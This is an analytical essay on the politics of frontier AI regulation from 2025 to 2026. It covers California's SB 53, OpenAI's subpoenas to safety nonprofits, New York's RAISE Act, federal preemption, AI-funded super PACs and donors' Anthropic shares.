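Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments that narrowed it and five days before its final passage. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that it was the only major lab to do so. Anthropic's statement also asked that developers give more detail about their tests than the bill required and that regulators be able to update the rules, a power close to the one Wiener had just removed.

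OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as registered supporters or opponents of the bill, but they were not neutral. Meta lobbied against it. The Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, opposed it outright, and the three associations that complained about small developers opposed it unless legislators amended it.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom while legislators were still negotiating. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the main requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later described OpenAI as "one of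 a few labs" that tested their models with the American and British government institutes. An exemption that only a few well-connected labs could easily use would favor incumbents more than anything the sponsors proposed.

OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. The enacted law lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Politico reported that Wiener had made his September amendments with apparent input from OpenAI and others. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill, and Kwon insisted that OpenAI had never opposed it. Calvin said he laughed out loud at Lehane's description.

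### OpenAI's subpoenas

Calvin had a particular reason to laugh because in August, while the legislature was considering the bill, a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home at dinner time. The subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, was part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk.

Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In February 2025 he had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI. According to Malay Mail (2025), OpenAI said he had tried to enlist Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in the bid, but Zuckerberg did not join. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment, which gave it a legitimate interest in whether he was secretly paying its critics. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a statement from an outsider to help the court, that supported some of Musk's arguments.

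OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. Only some are safety groups, but all had criticised or questioned OpenAI's restructuring.

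The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced the nine requests made to Encode, which Kwon himself had published. Six of them concerned Musk, his associates or a bid for OpenAI, though two of the six also covered contacts with Meta and the Future of Life Institute. The remaining three had no such limit. They demanded

- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates
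- all documents about OpenAI's governance and possible changes to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI".

The last request would have covered Encode's private discussions with legislators about a bill that OpenAI was trying to change. It could also have exposed current or former OpenAI employees who had spoken to Encode about the bill, which was meant to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for similar material on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have blocked the restructuring. Its subpoena to The Midas Project asked about funding, governance and investment in OpenAI, but did not mention SB 53.

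### The suspicion of rival money

OpenAI gave a consistent explanation for all this. Kwon wrote that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with others who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Al-Sibai writes in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* that the company's suspicions extended beyond Musk and Zuckerberg, potentially to two Anthropic investors, Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

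OpenAI, itself a frontier lab, was accusing safety groups of serving other companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such groups serve the labs in general, since OpenAI would be unlikely to subpoena its own front organisations. The groups could still be serving one of its rivals.

Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it. It refused to hand over any documents and, according to Calvin, heard nothing more. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk paid him, he would have answered "man I wish". His organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

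One of OpenAI's clues was plainly wrong. It suspected a link to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street. The Future of Life Institute did have a past connection to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, but that donation was publicly known and came a decade before the subpoenas.

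These denials answer the accusation about Musk much better than the one about Anthropic's investors, because a group that has never taken Musk's money can still receive grants from someone who owns shares in another lab. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, pointed out that Encode had disclosed funding information in its amicus brief. That is a good reply to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't rule out a funder with an interest in a competitor.

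Kwon also defended the wording of the subpoenas. He said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the request about SB 53 had to be read alongside the many references to Musk. Page considered it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief, and noted that several of the groups had not filed one. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the case, and that answering them would cost a great deal.

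The subpoenas burdened these small organisations. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who would work for free. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one because of the dispute with OpenAI. Calvin admitted that if OpenAI had meant to make Encode's work harder, it had partly succeeded. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

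### What the court established

In August a judge in the Musk case said she was reconsidering her earlier decision to let OpenAI seek evidence about his takeover plans, after seeing how much it was demanding. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August the court blocked, for the time being, further demands about the bid and Meta's role in it. The ruling concerned the scope and timing of the evidence and did not establish that nobody had funded the nonprofits. By October, Kwon was writing that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

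The trial did not answer them either. OpenAI won in 2026 because Musk had sued too late, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs' motion to get depositions* (2026) notes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that shortly before OpenAI won, Kwon urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's efforts to block the restructuring. But OpenAI has not produced evidence that Musk, Meta or any other competitor directed Encode or The Midas Project, though it had a strong incentive to publish any it had.

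### The White House accuses Anthropic

On 14 October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

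Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had written that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made" and that developers do not fully understand the powerful systems they are growing. Clark replied that work with start-ups had informed Anthropic's views on regulation and that the company wanted a federal standard. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had no reason to harm them.

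Amodei's point about customers addresses only part of the charge. A start-up that builds a product on Anthropic's model is a customer, but one that trains its own model is a competitor, and a lab could gain if regulation turned competitors into customers. The better defence is SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempts start-ups of both kinds from the main duties.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused the safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He also said they had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence.

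There is some truth in this. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, and a company is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and another for Texas, so a California law affects the whole country. But the objection is to one state setting national policy, and it would apply equally to a group with no ties to Anthropic. Krishnan's version also puts the safety groups in charge, whereas Sacks had blamed Anthropic.

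Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he called the dispute a real philosophical divide. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought the company did harm because a lab that warns about AI while building it "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Sacks, by contrast, objected that Anthropic slows the AI race down.

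Sacks changed his argument in March 2026, saying on the *All-In* podcast that Anthropic wanted companies to need the federal government's permission to release models or sell advanced chips. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site, reported that he accepted Anthropic's motive might be ideological but still called the result "a form of regulatory capture". He argued that such rules would favour large companies and keep newcomers out.

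This argument is better than his first because it no longer depends on knowing anyone's motives. It is now the effect claim, which alone does not meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. It is a strong criticism of licences, but it does not apply to SB 53, which does not require permission to train or release a model.

### Who led and who followed

Sacks's first claim, that Anthropic was the main force behind state regulation, does not fit the order of events in California. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking for it to be weakened. They also sponsored SB 53 from its early stages, months before Anthropic endorsed it. Their coalition included the state's main federation of labour unions, the University of California, privacy campaigners and parents' groups, some of whom wanted different things from the bill. When the Assembly passed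 SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) gave the public computing cluster at least as much prominence as safety.

The law's content fits Sacks's theory better than the dates do. In 2024 legislators rejected five of Anthropic's requests for SB 1047, and SB 53 meets all five in substance. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, excludes contractors from the whistleblower protections, requires no identity checks for cloud customers, has no open-ended category of harm, and does not let any state agency lower the computing threshold. Its central idea, that companies should publish a plan and tell the truth about it, was also in Anthropic's 2024 letter.

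This could have happened without Anthropic asking again. Wiener and the sponsors knew why the governor had vetoed the previous bill, and an endorsement from a leading lab would help persuade him to sign this one, so they had good reason to write a bill Anthropic could support. Other companies wanted many of the same changes, and the committee attributed the removal of contractors to the concerns of opponents, who did not include Anthropic. SB 53 also omits shared liability for a catastrophe, the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have hurt a careless lab most.

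Anthropic also later hired Cuéllar, who had helped lead the group whose recommendations shaped the bill, as its first chief global affairs officer. Stigler's theory predicts such moves, and they deserve suspicion. But Li, who led the group with him, had founded a company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the fiercest opponents of SB 1047. The law also dropped the independent audits that would have followed from their joint report.

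The campaign for SB 53 is therefore best described as the work of independent groups that Anthropic joined late, although those groups considered what Anthropic would accept. They had an agenda before Anthropic supported it, and they settled for much less than they had first wanted. The most useful evidence on whether such groups depend on labs comes from The Midas Project, which supported SB 53 alongside Anthropic and which OpenAI suspected of working for a rival. In March 2025, it had publicly pointed out that Anthropic had removed from its website several safety commitments made under President Biden.

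## New York's RAISE Act, federal preemption and election spending, 2025–2026

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, a month before Wiener turned SB 53 into a full safety bill. The act made its author a target in the first American elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws. OpenAI's president, his wife and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz put $75 million into a rival network that wants Congress to override state laws.

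### The bill that New York passed

Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan and a former computer engineer, sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have to write a safety plan, publish it without the sensitive parts, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack that killed or seriously injured 100 people. Unlike SB 1047, which had a similar prohibition, the New York bill did not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

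Bores argued that the leading labs had already promised to write safety plans, so the bill mostly required them to keep that promise. Trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it anyway. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill looked too broad, and that fines of millions of dollars for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. Gounardes correctly replied that the bill didn't apply to small companies. Less than a year later, Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to a campaign network trying to elect Bores to Congress.

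This history is hard to reconcile with the direction claim. An Anthropic co-founder had used the start-up argument against the bill, much as Andreessen Horowitz did, and the company's money came long after Bores had written the bill.

### What Governor Hochul changed

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing almost all of the RAISE Act's text with language from SB 53, California's milder law. She and the legislators compromised, and she signed the bill in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

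| | As passed, June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties |
| Main duty | Write a safety plan and put safeguards in place | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No separate prohibition |
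| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, later $30 million | $1 million, later $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The industry's main gains were the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models and a 90% cut in fines. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained an office to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the signed version while asking for a federal law.

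The new threshold helped challengers as well as the largest labs. The bill that passed in June would have covered a start-up that had raised $2 billion and spent $300 million training a model but had hardly any customers. The signed law exempts such a company from the main duties until its revenue exceeds $500 million. The claim that the legislation in effect favors the largest labs is therefore weaker for the signed law than for the original bill. However, the exemption leaves a gap in safety, because a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

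### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz revised the moratorium so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

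Most of the large companies wanted some form of preemption. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House to exempt labs from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz wanted a single national standard. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency law instead.

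Safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute also opposed the moratorium, but they were a small part of the opposition. State attorneys general and governors from both parties objected, as did child-safety campaigners and some of President Trump's most populist supporters. Opposition this broad can explain the 99-to-1 vote without any influence from labs or think tanks.

Republican leaders tried again in November by proposing to add preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and putting some states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

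The case for preemption rests partly on the same reasoning as the charge that regulation gives large labs a moat: learning fifty sets of rules is a fixed cost, which weighs more heavily on small companies. That argument is reasonable for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to many small businesses, but weak against the RAISE Act or SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to small businesses. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a company that obtained preemption to escape a useful state law would itself have captured policy.

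### Two campaign networks

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

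Nearly all of Leading the Future's money came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman. The group raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, of which Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, according to the group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile based on federal election filings, puts the receipts of the network's super PACs at $80.8 million. About $5 million of this seems to be a transfer from the main committee to an affiliate, which would leave about $76 million in new money.

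By April 2026 the network itself claimed that it and its affiliates had raised much more, over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First in response. Carson had also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may take part in politics without naming its donors. It is linked to three super PACs: Public First; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democratic candidates; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republican candidates.

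On 12 February 2026, the day after Andreessen Horowitz's second large gift, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. By 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for the group on 21 July.

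| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to a super PAC |
| Total claimed by the network | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026 |
| Spending on candidates in filings | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
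| Spending on Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |

Citation Needed's *Public First*, the source for that network's spending, describes Anthropic as its chief funder. This overstates Anthropic's role if Public First Action is right that it had raised over $100 million, including the July gift, because Anthropic's share would then be below 40%. The company's employees and investors may have given much of the rest, but outsiders cannot check because most of the donors are undisclosed.

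### The primary that Bores lost

Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decides the winner. Leading the Future made him its first target. By February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

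Some of the attack advertisements were about Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores had left during Trump's first term and said he objected to that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers. The network wanted lighter AI regulation but did not rely on arguments about it in its campaign against Bores, presumably because Manhattan voters did not share its view.

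In the week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the race as a proxy battle between two wings of the technology industry. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million for Bores on top of the money from groups that Anthropic partly funded.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. Public First spent about $1.60 for every dollar that Leading the Future spent and still lost. Leading the Future can claim a success, though the result does not prove that its advertisements caused his defeat. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future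 AI Super PAC*, 2026).

Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered in the November general election, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Public First's Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, while most of its Republicans lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That overstates the effect of either side's money, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and wins mostly followed party.

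### Who controls Public First's money

Among these cases, Public First is the strongest evidence that part of the safety coalition now spends a lab's money. The foundation grants to Horizon and RAND came from people with ties to labs, but Public First received a large sum directly from a lab, and it works on laws that would apply to that lab.

Anthropic says its $40 million can be used only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction means less than it appears to, because a restricted gift can free up other money in the recipient's budget. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can use the gift for all its planned education work and move the $15 million it had set aside for education to elections, without violating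 the restriction.

Tax law strengthens this effect. A 501(c)(4) may take part in elections if that is not its primary activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it may spend on elections. Public First Action gave its main super PAC $1 million on 24 February, twelve days after Anthropic announced its first donation to the group. That money may not have come from Anthropic, but the donation made it easier for the group to afford the contribution.

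The personal gifts carried no such restriction. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows the super PAC took in $3.41 million between April and June. Amodei gave $1 million on 4 May, and five Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million more in June, mostly in the two weeks before the Bores primary. Together they supplied 92% of the quarter's receipts. The super PAC passed $3.3 million to other committees that quarter. A Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000, both against their employers' apparent interests.

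Carson and Stewart lead the network, and Anthropic has no formal control over it. Their choice of candidates is some evidence that they use their own judgment. Bores had written a bill that Clark thought too broad, and Wiener had written one that Anthropic refused to support until he weakened it. An organisation taking orders from Anthropic would more likely have chosen politicians who had followed the company's advice from the start.

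But a donor this large can influence a group without giving orders. Anthropic's first announcement listed the policies that Public First Action would promote: transparency for frontier labs, no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on chips, and rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company could stop giving if the list changed. Carson had opposed preemption before Anthropic gave him any money, so the donation probably did not change his mind, but it made him far more powerful than advocates whose views a lab would not fund. The former congressional staffer described this kind of dependence to Wei and colleagues, and it can arise without either side being dishonest.

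### What Anthropic could gain

Anthropic wrote that the policies were not for its own benefit, because good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups, and the thresholds in the California and New York laws support that answer.

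It is less convincing about the other items on the list. Export controls would slow Chinese labs, several of which give away models that compete with Anthropic's. In July the company also asked for measures against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets a competitor copy some of what Anthropic spent years and billions of dollars developing. Both policies have security reasons behind them, and many people with no stake in Anthropic favour them, but they would protect its business more directly than any safety framework would.

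However, Anthropic now asks for stricter rules than the states have adopted. In its July announcement, it called transparency alone "insufficient" and said governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A power to block releases would constrain whichever company is ahead, and in 2026 that was often Anthropic. It could also hinder newcomers, as licences might have in 2023.

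*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warns investors that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence does not show that Anthropic expects to lose money. Lansing suspects that Anthropic's stance on safety is good publicity and that the company wants to control how it is regulated. Anthropic does benefit from being trusted, because it sells to banks and governments, and from having allies in Congress.

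Another, simpler explanation for the donation is that Anthropic, which had opposed preemption since 2025, had to fund opposition to Leading the Future or accept losing the argument. Leading the Future had over $75 million and was openly trying to defeat politicians who favoured AI rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

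### Groups outside the network

Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are separate organisations from Public First, with their own leaders. They were working on state laws before Public First existed. Anthropic's $40 million is therefore not evidence that these groups spend Anthropic's money. However, a group may benefit from Public First's campaigns without receiving money from it, and shared donors could connect these groups to Public First.

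Several other committees spent money on the same side in 2026. Gage distinguishes Public First from what she calls AI populists, who care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. These populists include Tomorrow Together, run by Democratic campaign strategists, and Guardrails Alliance, which has received money from teachers' unions and employees of AI companies. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic". If it succeeded, it would hurt Public First as well as Leading the Future.

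Gage counts $44.4 million in election spending by all the super PACs that favour regulation, against $27.9 million by those that oppose it. Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future alone is nearly $10 million higher than Gage's total for all the opponents, so it is unclear which side spent more. But the figures do show that safety advocates are no longer penniless activists facing the whole industry, as they could fairly have described themselves during the fight over SB 1047.

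### Illinois and the divided labs

Illinois went further than California or New York. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Safety groups had twice failed to get compulsory audits in California, where SB 1047 included them but never became law, and legislators removed them from SB 53.

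An audit costs more than publishing a document, and an outside auditor can contradict a company's account of itself. As with SB 1047, the cost would be hardest on developers that had just become large enough to be covered. The law also creates work for evaluators and auditors. Some of them belong to the safety movement and gain from the law, as critics said Dan Hendrycks would have gained from SB 1047.

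OpenAI had supported a very different bill in Illinois earlier in the year. Wired reported in April that the company had testified for SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. Anthropic opposed the bill. A lab could have avoided paying for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness, partly by publishing documents that the leading labs already published. A safety law that served a frontier lab's interests might look much like this one, and OpenAI argued for it without needing a safety group to do so.

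By the summer of 2026 the labs were on opposite sides over preemption and liability, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for opposing campaigns. Meta had its own political committees, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, puts their spending at $1.9 million by late June. A safety group cannot serve the interests of all these companies at once. Anyone who calls such a group an extension of the labs has to say which one, and Anthropic is the only plausible answer for Public First.

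The same question applies to Leading the Future. According to Gage, its backers hold that regulation entrenches incumbents. Yet about a third of its money came from OpenAI's president and his wife, who would benefit from regulation if that were true.

Despite the split, the labs have some interests in common. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors as a single "Big AI" that gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Grouping them is sensible for a watchdog worried about money in elections, since voters had no say in how either side chose its targets. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted the RAISE Act once Hochul had weakened it, and both wanted a federal standard, though they disagreed about how strict it should be. Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill would also have overridden some state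 laws. A safety group that wants stricter rules than any lab will accept may find that Anthropic supports it against OpenAI one year and opposes it the next.

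## Donors who own Anthropic shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Some of the largest donors to AI safety groups had invested in it years earlier, and its founders and employees plan to become large donors too. Critics of the groups now talk about these shares more than about any bill. A group can oppose Anthropic on California legislation and still depend on donors who have more to give when Anthropic does well.

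### The early investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were already funding AI safety work. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, although a pause would have hurt Anthropic.

Moskovitz's stake matters more because his money supports more safety groups. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give to their foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving chooses most of the foundation's recipients. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, much of it to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

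Besides the millions for Horizon and RAND, GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists grants of $5.16 million and $4.03 million to the Center for AI Safety. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in Smith's (2026) *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

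Pollard, citing a spokesperson, writes that Moskovitz and his wife moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. The Washington Examiner describes the nonprofit as Moskovitz's charity and gives the stake's reported value as roughly $500 million. After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer gains if Anthropic's share price rises, but the nonprofit does, and it can then make larger grants. The nonprofit would have to sell the shares to remove that conflict as well.

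### Is the stake worth $7.7 billion?

On 14 September 2026, Kevin Bass, a commentator who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), wrote that the stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Other critics have widely repeated the $7.7 billion figure.

It is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that they valued it at $965 billion by June 2026. If the $500 million stake grew in proportion, it would have been worth about $7.8 billion. But Anthropic issued new shares to other investors during that time, which reduced the fraction of the company each existing share represents. If that fraction fell by a fifth, the stake would have been worth about $6.3 billion.

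No public filing confirms Bass's figure. The tax returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* run only to June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation's net assets at that point were $7.76 billion, which is close to Bass's figure but covers everything it owned. Public filings also don't confirm that Good Ventures is the nonprofit that received the shares. If it did, and its other assets have kept their value, a stake of $7.7 billion would make up about half of its portfolio.

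Judging by its tax returns, Good Ventures would probably survive if Anthropic failed. In the year to June 2024, it paid out $377 million and took in $801 million in contributions. Without any Anthropic shares, it could have kept paying out at that rate for about 20 years. This is evidence against Bass's conclusion that the safety groups cannot let Anthropic fail because many of the organisations that fund them would fail too.

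Bass's argument has grown stronger since then, because Coefficient is spending much faster. Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and at that rate $7.76 billion would last less than four years. When Coefficient raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". It is therefore already planning on more money, probably from AI fortunes. If Bass's figure is right, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the nonprofit about $770 million, twice what Good Ventures paid out in the year to June 2024.

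### The founders' and employees' gifts

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offering price of $83, 80% of that is worth $112 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have not decided who will receive the money.

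Anthropic's founders would keep most of their power over the company even if they gave away nearly all their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the board.

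Anthropic matches gifts from its employees, which raises a different problem. About half of the staff take part in a programme in which the company gives three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share from a newer employee. If a longer-serving employee gives a safety group $1 million of shares, Anthropic gives it another $3 million. A group that accepts gifts from employees but refuses corporate money would have to decide whether to turn down the match.

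| Money | Amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, 2025 | About $500 million | Press report |
| The same stake, September 2026 | Over $7.7 billion | Bass's claim, with no filing to confirm it |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Share count and offering price; the pledges are not binding |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $23 billion | TechCrunch estimate |
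| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | TechCrunch estimate, at $95 a share |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | 846.8 million shares in the company's filing, at $87.64 each |

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and owns it outright. The company says the fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, for instance to help with AI's effects on workers. It has not said when the fund will start paying out.

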